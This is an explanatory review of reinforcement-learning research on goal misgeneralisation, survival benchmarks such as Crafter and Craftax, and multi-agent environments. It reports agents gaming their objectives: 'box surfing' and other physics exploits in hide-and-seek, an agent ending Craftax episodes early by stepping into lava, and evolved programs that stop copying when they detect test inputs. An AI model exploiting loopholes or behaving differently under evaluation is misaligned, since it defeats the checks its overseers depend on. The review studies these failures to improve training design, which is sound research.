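$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

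The left-hand sum is the probability of seeing that path from an agent pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals with weights η. The right-hand sum is the probability of seeing it from a "device", a policy d that nobody has optimised for any goal. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it gets low reward in the changed environment and the agent explanation is more probable on average. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent's path and 30 as a device's. Lower values mean higher probability, so this was purposeful movement to the wrong place. In another test, the start moved and a policy that had memorised its route got stuck. Its path scored 72 as an agent's and 69 as a device's, which favours the device explanation. These sums quickly become impractical to compute in larger worlds, so for games such as CoinRun,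 researchers still have to infer the goal from tests like the passable wall.

### Goals that pay sooner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the task consisted almost entirely of collecting keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. They suggest this happens partly because an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so a policy aimed at keys gets more frequent feedback.

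The effect of delay is easy to work out in the berry-and-cave world from earlier. Suppose that an agent can spend 200 steps in one of two ways. It can pick berries, which pay 1 every ten steps and yield 20 in all. Or it can try to make a tool, which pays 50 at the end if it works and nothing if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 50p. The tool is therefore the better choice only when

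$$50p > 20, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.4.$$

A beginner succeeds in far fewer than 40% of its attempts to make the tool. Suppose that making it takes five stages, and the agent gets each of them right half the time. It then succeeds in about 3% of attempts, for an average return of 1.6. At 80% per stage, it succeeds in 33% of attempts and averages 16.4, which is still less than the return from berries. Each stage has to work about 83% of the time before the tool matches the berries. A learning algorithm that favours whatever has given the highest return so far shifts the agent towards berries. The agent then practises making the tool less often, so its success rate may never reach the point at which the tool gives the higher return. Some designers help agents reach that point sooner by adding a one-time reward for each milestone, such as the first pickaxe.

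Discounting makes things worse for the tool:

| Discount factor γ | Berries over 200 steps | Tool, if it never fails | Success rate at which the tool breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 0.999 | 18.1 | 41.0 | 44% |
| 0.995 | 12.4 | 18.4 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 8.3 | 6.8 | impossible |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that can make the tool perfectly every time should still pick berries. If the designer wanted tools, more training won't help, because picking berries is the best solution to the problem the designer set. Without discounting, making the tool is better, and an agent that picks berries has failed to find that solution.

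Long runs of failure also give an agent little to learn from. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that when a language model's attempts at a task all earn nearly the same reward, that task contributes little to the training update, and the model's reasoning can drift towards stock templates that don't depend on the task.

Some models also tend to favour the nearest subgoal in environments they weren't trained in. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "take" and "clean". Some tasks have two parts that the agent can do in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. Others require a particular order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a side table. One of the models, JEV, which picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, completed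 70.8% of the two-object tasks but only 14.7% of those with a required order.

The researchers then collected 116 states in which the agent stood at the destination holding, for example, a cold mug. Putting the mug on the table would take one action, while heating it would take several. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to the easier subgoal and 14.6% to the one that had to come first. When the researchers cut the easier subgoal from the instruction, leaving only the heating, JEV gave 77.6% to the required step. All six models shifted in the same direction, so they could evidently identify that step when the instruction didn't include the easier subgoal.

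A hint to consider possible dependencies between the requirements barely helped, changing the six models' success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding a worked example about a mug helped some of them more. One version of the model Qwen rose from 41.7% to 58.3%, and JEV from 19.0% to 24.1%, but the strongest model fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

The models had already been trained and were only answering questions, so the results can't show that agents learn to prefer quick rewards. Three of the six also had their reasoning switched off, and might have done better with it on. The models may also have simply been matching words. Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that such models tend to choose commands that mention the task's objects, and cutting "on the side table" from the instruction removes both the subgoal and the words that the tempting command matches.

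In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a small language model in ALFWorld with a reward for the final outcome alone, and it completed 72.8% of tasks. They then had JEV score every action in each finished episode by whether it had helped, and added those scores to the training signal. The completion rate rose to 82.9% overall, and to 86.8% on tasks with a required order. This fits the berry arithmetic, since a score for heating the mug gives the agent credit for a step that would otherwise be rewarded only at the end.

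### Is the specification to blame?

A sceptic might blame all of this on poor specification, since Sims asked for speed and got it. On this view, we need not suppose that agents favour simple solutions, and the remedy is to write better reward rules.

One way to check whether the reward was misstated is to score the unwanted behaviour by the original rule. The toppling creatures score well, so the sceptic is right about them. The CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves, even though the rule only ever rewarded the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that this low score distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a misstated reward. The berry-picker could be either case, depending on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, it earns as much as possible under the designer's formula, but without discounting it earns less than it could.

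The sceptic could broaden "specification" to include the training levels as well as the reward. The 2% result gives this some support, because moving the coin in a few levels would have largely prevented the failure. But "specification" would then cover everything the designer chose, and it still wouldn't explain why the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, since the levels were equally consistent with both.

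Where the rule was at fault, that explains why falling over could score, but not why the search found falling before walking. An example collected by Lehman and colleagues suggests a reason. Watson and Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels in small robots that had to reach a lamp. A well-known design steers towards the light with slight corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there in loops. The researchers found that a very large range of connection strengths produces spinning, while the well-known design needs a delicate balance. A search that starts at random is therefore much more likely to find spinning. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots, so it was arguably the better solution here, even though nobody had planned it.

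"A preference for simplicity" is also too strong a description. Programs evolved by similar methods have tended to grow longer, filling up with junk code that does nothing except make random changes less likely to break something important. These programs were easy for the search to keep but weren't simple by any ordinary measure. The explanation also risks being circular, since people tend to call a goal "easier" after seeing an agent learn it. Langosco and colleagues say only that moving right "appears to be easier" to learn than seeking the coin. The range of spinning designs and the 40% threshold are better evidence, because we can work them out without looking at what the agent learned. They support the modest claim that training tends to find the policies its search reaches soonest and loses least easily.

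Specifying the goal better is sound advice, but designers often discover the flaws in a specification only after agents exploit them. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop their copying rate from rising. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs. When he changed the inputs to match normal conditions, the programs began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test. He succeeded only when he tracked copying rates down each line of descent.

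A richer environment may not stop agents from learning shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues argue that complex environments contain many stand-ins for a hard goal, and that many of these are simpler or rewarded sooner. They note that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly care about things like food and love. A survival world with hunger, tools and rivals contains many such stand-ins. Variety alone doesn't remove them either. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels still ran past the coin when it was moved, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

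## How are survival and resource goals built into one world?

Closing one shortcut, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun, may leave an agent free to find another. Worlds that combine survival with gathering and toolmaking are meant to close several shortcuts at once. Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game mentioned earlier, is simple enough to examine rule by rule.

### How Crafter works

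*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simplified and much faster relative of Minecraft. The agent lives on a map of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. It sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, centred on itself, with its inventory displayed below. Its 17 actions cover moving, sleeping, interacting with whatever is in front of it, placing objects and making tools.

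The agent has levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the agent restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes, and sleeping somewhere monsters can't reach. If any of these three hits zero, the agent starts to lose health, and it dies when its health runs out. Zombies roam the grassland, and more of them appear at night, when the agent also sees less. Skeletons in the caves shoot arrows. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

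Crafter has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Its reward also falls by 0.1 for every health point it loses and rises by 0.1 for every point it recovers. Health never exceeds nine points, so achievements make up nearly all of a good return.

### Which shortcut each rule closes

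Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so an agent cannot replay a memorised route as the Brute did on Atari. A blind sweep like the one in the 5-by-5 grid is also difficult. The map has only 4,096 cells, so Crafter's limit of 10,000 steps would be enough for a sweep, but the agent would walk into lakes and rock and would have to find food and water on the way. Hunger and thirst therefore hinder blind sweeping much as a tight move limit did in the small grid.

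New maps don't remove the regularities that all maps share, as CoinRun showed. In Crafter, for example, ores always lie in the mountains. An agent that heads for the mountains to find iron uses this regularity, although most people would call this a skill.

An agent in Crafter also can't take the shortcut of doing nothing, because its needs run down and it would starve. Hafner points out that in many earlier environments the player could survive by standing still. Ruling out this shortcut matters most when an agent trains without the designer's reward and pursues a general objective instead, such as keeping its surroundings predictable, because standing still can meet that objective perfectly. The needs also make the agent's goals conflict, since every trip to look for iron uses up food and water.

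The chain of tools prevents an agent from getting far by shallow play. To collect a diamond, the agent must first do all of the following:

- collect wood, place a table and make a wood pickaxe
- use that pickaxe to collect stone and coal
- make a stone pickaxe, and use it to collect iron
- build a furnace from stone, and make an iron pickaxe beside it

The diamond comes after nine other achievements. If an agent completed each of the ten steps 80% of the time, it would get a diamond in about 11% of episodes. An agent that wanders at random has almost no chance. Unlike the tool in the berry-and-cave example, each step here earns its own reward, so the agent can start learning before it completes the whole chain. Other achievements, such as drinking and defeating a zombie, are outside the chain and test how widely the agent explores.

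Rewarding only the first unlock stops the agent from accumulating reward by repeating an easy achievement. If every drink earned +1, an agent beside a lake could earn as much from 22 drinks as from unlocking all 22 achievements. Under Crafter's rule, a second drink is useful only because it keeps the agent alive and healthy.

The narrow view is meant to stop agents from succeeding without memory. The agent sees 63 cells at a time, about 1.5% of the map, so Hafner reasons that it must remember where the lakes and grassland are and which areas it has already searched for diamonds. But in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent without any memory on Craftax-Classic, a faster rewrite of Crafter. After 10 billion steps, it unlocked almost every achievement in each episode. As with the blind StarCraft teams, its success shows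 that those achievements don't need memory. Memory might still help with the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant that the agent has grown, on which it remained unreliable.

The inventory display seems to be part of the explanation. Naderi and colleagues examined the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They took pairs of states, one from early in an episode and one from late, and swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both states. The agent could therefore use its inventory to estimate how many achievements were left, without remembering what it had done.

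The estimates also reflected the chain of tools. The researchers added or removed a diamond and an iron pickaxe while keeping the rest of the state fixed. In 95.6% of the states tested, the estimate was highest when both were present. An agent that had only associated diamonds with reward would have given a high estimate with or without the pickaxe.

### How the score rewards breadth

Agents in Crafter learn from the reward, but Hafner compares them by a separate score:

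$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

Here N is 22, and $s_i$ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The score is a geometric mean of the success rates. Adding 1 to each rate keeps the logarithm defined when an agent never unlocks an achievement.

Suppose one agent unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other 11. Half of its logarithms are ln 101, or about 4.62, and the other half are zero, so they average 2.31 and give a score of about 9%. A second agent unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its episodes. All its logarithms are ln 51, so its score is 50%. Both agents average 11 achievements per episode and earn about the same return, but the second has shown a much wider range of abilities.

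An improvement that adds more to the reward can therefore add less to the score. Raising the success rate for wood from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the average return, while raising the rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds only 0.01. In the score's sum of logarithms, however, the diamond improvement adds about 13 times as much as the wood improvement.

The score can also overstate the ability of an agent that rarely succeeds at anything. An agent that unlocked each of the 22 achievements in 9% of its episodes would match the first agent's score while averaging only about two achievements per episode, so it makes sense to read the score alongside the return.

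Hafner also warns that an agent with limited capacity may raise its reward by mastering the easy tasks and ignoring the hard ones, though this raises the score only slowly. The first-unlock rule doesn't prevent this, because it stops the agent from earning reward twice for drinking but still gives no more reward for a diamond than for a drink.

### Results from 2021 and since

Hafner gave each learning agent one million steps and counted every training episode, including the early ones. The score therefore measures how quickly an agent learns as well as what it can do by the end of training. The table shows Hafner's results.

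| Player | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore, without reward | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND, without reward | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

DreamerV2 learns a model of the world and trains inside it. PPO is the single-agent method that MAPPO is based on, and Rainbow extends DQN. Plan2Explore and RND received no reward from the game and were trained to seek novelty instead.

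DreamerV2 earned 63% of the human experts' return but only a fifth of their score, because it rarely or never unlocked the harder achievements. Rainbow had a higher return than PPO but a lower score. Rainbow learned to drink and find food, while PPO also occasionally collected coal and made stone tools. This is what we would expect if Rainbow had concentrated on easy achievements, but the differences between the two agents are small compared with the variation between runs.

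These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Craftax* (2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster than the original game. PPO can complete a billion steps there in under an hour on one graphics processor, and it averages 90% of the maximum reward. Even five million steps make a large difference, as PPO scored 24.8% on Craftax-Classic with that budget in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026). The game's rules hardly changed between these experiments, so much of PPO's poor result in 2021 came from a lack of experience. Hafner had limited the number of steps on purpose, to compare learning methods rather than computing budgets.

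### An exit through lava

With more training, the agent also learned a shortcut that the survival game's rules allowed, which was to die early. In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes that Naderi and colleagues recorded after training, it died by stepping into lava. Half of the episodes lasted 632 steps or fewer, and only five reached the 10,000-step limit.

The reward rule explains why. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so after unlocking most of them the agent has little left to gain. Staying alive still carries a cost, because hunger, thirst and monsters take away health. The agent can earn that reward back by recovering, but discounting makes the later gain worth less than the earlier loss. With γ = 0.99, losing a health point now and recovering it 50 steps later is worth

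$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{50} \approx -0.04.$$

Starving reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 for each health point lost, whereas lava in Craftax-Classic ends the episode without a penalty. Hafner left out a separate penalty for dying because the reward already penalised lost health, but that reasoning doesn't apply to death by lava.

The timing of these deaths suggests that they were not accidents. In 99.2% of cases, the agent's food, water or energy had fallen to two or below just before it entered the lava. Hafner included these needs to keep agents active, but they had in effect given this agent a reason to end the episode.

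By the test used earlier, this is partly a fault in the reward rule, because an agent that has unlocked everything earns at least as much by stepping into lava as by staying alive. But the agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes. Lava also ended 64.2% of the episodes without a diamond, and in those the agent lost the chance to earn another point.

When the researchers added a penalty of −2 for dying, the agent stopped doing this, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often. So its low success rate on the two hardest achievements had been partly due to ending episodes early, not only to a lack of ability.

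### Avalon and survival as the only objective

Crafter mostly rewards progress, and survival is a means to it. A sword earns a point even if the agent never uses it, and a diamond has no use beyond its achievement. In Avalon, which Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues released in 2022, survival is the only objective. The agent explores three-dimensional worlds, where it has to find food and avoid dangers such as predators and long falls.

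Avalon's 20 tasks share the same reward rule, physics and actions, but differ in the worlds they use. In the simplest task, the agent has to reach food and eat it. In others, the food may be at the top of a cliff or on the far side of a gap, or it may be an animal that the agent has to hunt. Procedural generation creates new landscapes for each task.

Avalon doesn't reward climbing itself, so an agent has a reason to learn to climb only if climbing gets it food. The tasks share a reward rule, which also makes comparisons between them easier to interpret. If an agent succeeds at hunting but fails at climbing, a difference in reward rules can't be the cause.

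But this design places a heavier burden on the program that generates the worlds. If a gentle path leads around the back of the cliff, an agent can reach the food without learning to climb. The designer has to make sure that each world really requires the ability that it is supposed to test. An agent that can already feed itself safely also has no reason to learn anything further, which Crafter's rewards for new achievements do provide. (A third option is to base the reward on the needs themselves, as homeostatic rewards do.)

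Albrecht and colleagues found in 2022 that standard learning methods made progress on most of the tasks but remained far behind people. Like Hafner's baselines, these results are too old to be a good guide to what agents can do now.

### Nine floors and 226 points

Craftax takes the opposite approach from Avalon by adding rules, items and milestones. It extends Crafter with ideas from NetHack, the dungeon game on which MiniHack is based. Its world has eight more floors below the surface, beginning with a dungeon and the gnomish mines and ending with a fire realm, an ice realm and a graveyard. The agent can find or make bows, armour, potions and enchanted weapons. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), the agent has 43 actions and sees 99 cells, compared with 17 actions and 63 cells in Crafter. Cells that are too dark appear blank,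 so torches help the agent see.

Craftax still rewards only the first unlock of each achievement, but harder achievements are worth more:

| Reward for each achievement | Number of achievements | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 8 | 9 | 72 |
| All | 67 | 226 |

This partly addresses Hafner's concern about easy tasks. An agent that masters all 25 lowest-value achievements earns only 11% of the maximum. But a high value can't help an agent learn an achievement it has never unlocked, because the agent has never received that reward.

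*Multi-Agent Craftax* (November 2025), which introduces a version for several agents, described the single-agent game as unsolved and gave the best agent's average score as 18% of the maximum. Results have improved only slightly since then. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues trained agents partly on practice tasks that start from progress the agent has already made. After two billion steps, these agents averaged 20.7% of the maximum (46.7 points), compared with 18.5% (41.9 points) for PPO agents trained with the same network and number of steps but without the practice tasks.

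The highest average among these results is 48.55 points, or about 21.5%, from Dreaming in Code, a system in which a large language model writes practice levels for the agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes the method, and Zhu and colleagues cite the score. They also cite a public code repository whose agent reached 20.6% after four billion steps, so part of the improvement over 18% may come from longer training. The studies used different software versions and test procedures, so differences of a point or two between them mean little.

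Agents with much less experience do far worse. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), an agent that learns a model of the world earned 7.09% of the maximum after one million steps, the budget Hafner allowed in Crafter. That was higher than the earlier results in the paper's comparison.

### Which goals agents still never reach

An average of 21% doesn't show which abilities are missing. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail by turning Craftax into 512 separate goals and Craftax-Classic into 136. The agent receives one goal at a time, such as holding a piece of coal, standing beside a furnace or reaching a certain floor. The method learns about every goal from every step, including goals the agent wasn't pursuing. The table shows how often one version of the agent reached a selection of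 these goals after a billion steps.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one piece of wood | 100% | 100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Hold one piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Stand beside iron | 95–96% | 22–24% |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0% | 1% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |
| Stand beside a ripe plant | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the first floor below the surface | not in the game | 20% |
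| Reach any deeper floor | not in the game | 0% |

All diamond tools, armour and enchantments in full Craftax also had a 0% success rate, though the figures are rounded, so 0% can include a very rare success. Some of the other zeros have little to do with skill. For instance, one of the 512 goals is to hold between 95 and 99 pieces of coal, which isn't necessary to win the game.

In Craftax-Classic, the agent almost never collected iron, although it could meet each of the two requirements, making a stone pickaxe and standing beside iron, more than 90% of the time. One possible reason is that it learned the two goals separately, so it had no reason to bring a pickaxe when its goal was to stand beside iron. The training also set only goals that the agent had already reached at least once, perhaps by accident, so it may seldom have practised collecting iron.

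*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) links such goals by their prerequisites. A language model writes small programs, each of which defines a skill and lists what the agent needs first. If the agent's target is to mine iron and it has no stone pickaxe, the program switches the agent's current goal to making one and rewards the agent for doing so. After 100 million training steps, these agents had learned to make iron tools and mine diamonds in Craftax-Classic, while agents trained with two earlier methods for generating goals had not.

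The zeros in the table are therefore not a limit for all agents. Matthews and colleagues' own PPO-based version did much better on average in full Craftax, though many goals remained out of reach for every method they tried. Zhu and colleagues' agents reached the gnomish mines, the second floor below the surface, in 26.4% of episodes, and defeated a gnome warrior there in 20.3%.

The clearest gap is on the deepest floors. Zhu and colleagues tested six groups of agents over more than 180,000 episodes in total, and no agent unlocked any of the nine achievements worth 8 points, which belong to those floors. The agents therefore earned none of the hardest third of the available reward.

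Agents with similar average success rates can learn different things. Two of Zhu and colleagues' training runs used the same method and ended with nearly identical success rates on the 3-point achievements, 47.85% and 47.96%. One agent defeated a gnome warrior in 80% of the episodes in which it reached the mines, while the other reached the mines in 3,274 episodes and never defeated one.

An agent can also have a success rate of zero because it ignored the objective. Mitsides and colleagues report that agents given practice levels with a specific objective ignored it and collected the familiar early rewards, much as Hafner had warned. The language model that wrote the levels then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one that the agent was ignoring. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing the objective, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in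 the full game.

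## What do other agents add to the world?

Craftax's floors, monsters and recipes follow the same rules no matter how well an agent plays, so a designer who wants a harder game has to write more rules. Other learning agents can make a world harder without new rules.

Other agents change the task in two ways. It gets harder as they improve, because a rival that learns to forage well leaves less food for everyone else. The best action also depends on what the others do. For example, a hider might have two rocks to crouch behind, and a seeker might have time to check only one. If the seeker always checks the left rock, hiding behind the right one works every time, but it fails once the seeker learns to check the right rock instead. A memorised sequence of actions can be unbeatable in a fixed world, but here it works only until the rival adapts.

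The hider still doesn't have to look around. If it picks a rock at random, it escapes half the time, whatever the seeker does. So a rival can defeat a fixed habit without giving the agent a reason to observe its surroundings. Teammates can even make a world more predictable, as in Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, where agents that trained together settled on simple habits.

### Hide-and-seek

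*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) showed how far rivals could push each other in a simple game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, every hider earned +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents never earned a reward for touching an object.

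Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. Some 75 million episodes later, seekers dragged ramps to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Within another 10 million, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
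6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The researchers call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that agents set for one another by getting better. They had expected it to end with the fourth strategy. The fifth, "box surfing", exploits a quirk of the simulated physics. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. Another of the six strategies is a defence against box surfing.

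The agents found other exploits too. Some hiders left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that hiders also used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI says that agents find such loopholes "quite often". Box surfing was possible because the designers had been careless with the physics, although they had described the goal correctly. The seekers did find the hiders, so it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

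Rivalry alone wasn't enough to produce all six strategies. With randomly placed walls, agents went through all six, even in games between one hider and one seeker. Without walls, they reached four when team sizes varied and only two in one-on-one games.

Baker and colleagues also added food, which brought back the problem of agents settling for an easier goal. Hiders earned extra reward for eating while hidden, and each time they ate, new food appeared somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area, the hiders built a fort around the whole square. When its sides were a quarter as long, making its area about 56% larger, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. In another version, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped for a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time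 to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in.

The later strategies did not give agents a general skill with objects either. The researchers retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tests, and on three of them the agents learned faster and scored higher than agents starting from scratch. But in the tests of moving and placing objects, agents from the first stage, when none had yet used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory did improve. On a task that required returning to a starting point, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first.

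### How needs create social goals

In hide-and-seek, the reward rule sets the two teams against each other, but a survival world can create social goals even if its reward rule never mentions other agents. When food is scarce, whatever one agent eats is unavailable to the others, so agents benefit from arriving first or guarding a bush. If one agent has spare water and another has spare stone, both can gain by trading, and specialised roles can make trade necessary. A monster that would kill a lone agent gives two agents a reason to stay together.

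Scarcity can also produce a social dilemma, where what benefits each agent harms the group. Suppose two agents share a berry bush for two days. On the first day, a restrained agent picks two berries and a greedy one picks five. If both are restrained, the bush grows eight new berries overnight, but each greedy agent damages the bush and cuts the new crop by four. The agents split the new crop equally. The table shows how many berries the first agent ends up with.

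| First agent | Second agent is restrained | Second agent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 6 | 4 |
| Greedy | 7 | 5 |

Each agent gets one more berry by being greedy, whatever the other does, so both are greedy and get five each. They would have gotten six each if both had shown restraint.

A designer can remove the dilemma by giving each agent the group's total as its reward. The total is 12 if both are restrained, 11 if one is greedy and 10 if both are, so each agent now earns more reward by being restrained. But shared reward is harder to learn from, because in a group of four equally able agents, three quarters of each agent's reward comes from what the others did. The learning algorithm has to identify which of an agent's own actions affected the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

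### Craftax with several players

*Multi-Agent Craftax* compares the two kinds of reward in Craftax-MA, a version of the game that keeps the original rules and allows any number of agents. The researchers trained groups of up to four agents with MAPPO for a billion steps, with more animals and monsters for larger groups. At every group size, the agents earned less than 15% of the maximum reward.

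The average return per agent fell as the group grew, and it fell more with shared reward than with individual reward, which fits the idea that shared reward makes credit assignment harder. Competition probably explains some of the fall under individual reward, where agents in larger groups still collected food, water and stone less often.

A skilled person can finish Craftax alone, so Craftax-MA doesn't require teammates to help one another. The researchers therefore built a second version, Craftax-Coop, for three agents with different roles:

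| Role | Special abilities | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Forager | Only it can hunt animals, collect water and grow crops | Shelter and light from the Miner, defence from the Warrior |
| Miner | Only it can make pickaxes, place torches and build with stone | Food and water from the Forager, defence from the Warrior |
| Warrior | Does double damage, and only it can make swords of stone or better | Stone and ore from the Miner, food and water from the Forager |

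To trade, an agent broadcasts a request for something such as stone, and a teammate has ten steps to hand it over from any distance. An agent can also revive a dead teammate, and the episode ends only when all three are dead. The agents share all rewards, and the team can earn at most 581 points.

The researchers trained teams with three methods, again for a billion steps. MAPPO uses information about the whole game to estimate future reward during training. In IPPO, each agent learns separately with PPO. PQN estimates the value of each action. The MAPPO teams traded the most, and their Warriors made the most stone swords, which require stone from the Miner. IPPO's Warriors made fewer, and PQN's made none. The MAPPO teams also learned fastest at first, but they finished with the lowest return. The final returns were close and each method had only three runs, so the ranking may not hold up,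 but the number of trades is still a poor measure of how well a team is doing.

Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst. An agent that fails to collect water loses health only many steps later, so it's hard for the algorithm to connect the loss with its cause. When the researchers added 0.1 to the reward for every unit of food or water gained and subtracted 0.1 for every unit lost, returns rose noticeably. The bonuses alone can't account for the rise, because gains and losses cancel out over an episode except for the difference between starting and final stocks, and the game caps how much an agent can hold. The extra reward seems to have helped by giving the agent feedback sooner, much as a score for heating the mug helped the household agent.

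Without this help, the MAPPO teams gained only 2% of the maximum reward over another four billion training steps, and by the end they reached the gnomish mines in fewer than 2% of episodes.

### Sharing a world with experts

Other agents could also be teachers. A beginner that watched an expert make a pickaxe might learn the steps sooner than by trial and error. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested this in a multi-agent version of Craftax-Classic, where each agent earns its own reward under Crafter's usual rule.

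The researchers trained experts and then put them in a world with a new learner. The learner could see the experts throughout in one condition, and for only the first 50 steps of each episode in another. In a third, the experts were invisible to the learner but acted as usual. This is a careful control because in every condition the learner could use any tables the experts left behind, and only its chance to watch the experts changed.

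The researchers measured the benefit of watching with a "cultural transmission" score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}\right) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

The A terms are the learner's average number of achievements when it saw the experts throughout, for the first 50 steps or not at all ("solo"), and E is the experts' average. The learner averaged 14.44, 14.68 and 15.44 in these three conditions, and the experts averaged 15.84. The score is therefore −0.056, with an uncertainty of 0.083, so watching the experts made no detectable difference. Training the learner to predict what the other agents would do next didn't help either.

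But this test had little chance of finding a benefit, because the learner that couldn't see the experts was already almost as good as they were. Even if watching had let a learner catch up completely, the score would have been only about 0.025, far less than the uncertainty. A test with much better experts, or much less training for the learner, would better show whether agents can learn by watching.

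Ye and colleagues did find that agents benefited from one another's crafting tables. In groups of four that learned from scratch, more than 90% of crafting-table use involved a table that another agent had placed, which saved the user the wood needed to build one. Agents in groups also placed furnaces and collected coal more often than agents that trained alone, though their overall scores were similar.

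Shared reward reduced the number of achievements, probably because of credit assignment again. Encouraging competition also reduced it. Agents earned +1 for attacking another agent and lost 0.5 when attacked. An attack therefore earned as much as a new achievement and could be repeated, so some agents may have spent their time attacking instead. Agents also stayed further apart, which suggests that they tried to avoid being attacked. A reward for staying close together kept agents close but lowered their returns from the game itself. Staying near a teammate takes time away from exploring, and these agents apparently gained little from it.

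### Neural MMO and the trouble with survival as a goal

Competition appears more helpful in research on Neural MMO, a much more crowded world modelled on online role-playing games. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, reported that agents trained in large populations explored more and learned a progression of skills. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues' result. In a crowded world, an agent may have to travel further to find food that others haven't eaten, whereas a reward for hitting people gives it no reason to explore.

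*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) presents the current design of Neural MMO, which typically puts 128 agents into each newly generated world, while XLand's games are mostly for two. The agents forage for food and water, fight each other and computer-controlled characters, practise professions such as fishing and herbalism, and trade items on a market that covers the whole map.

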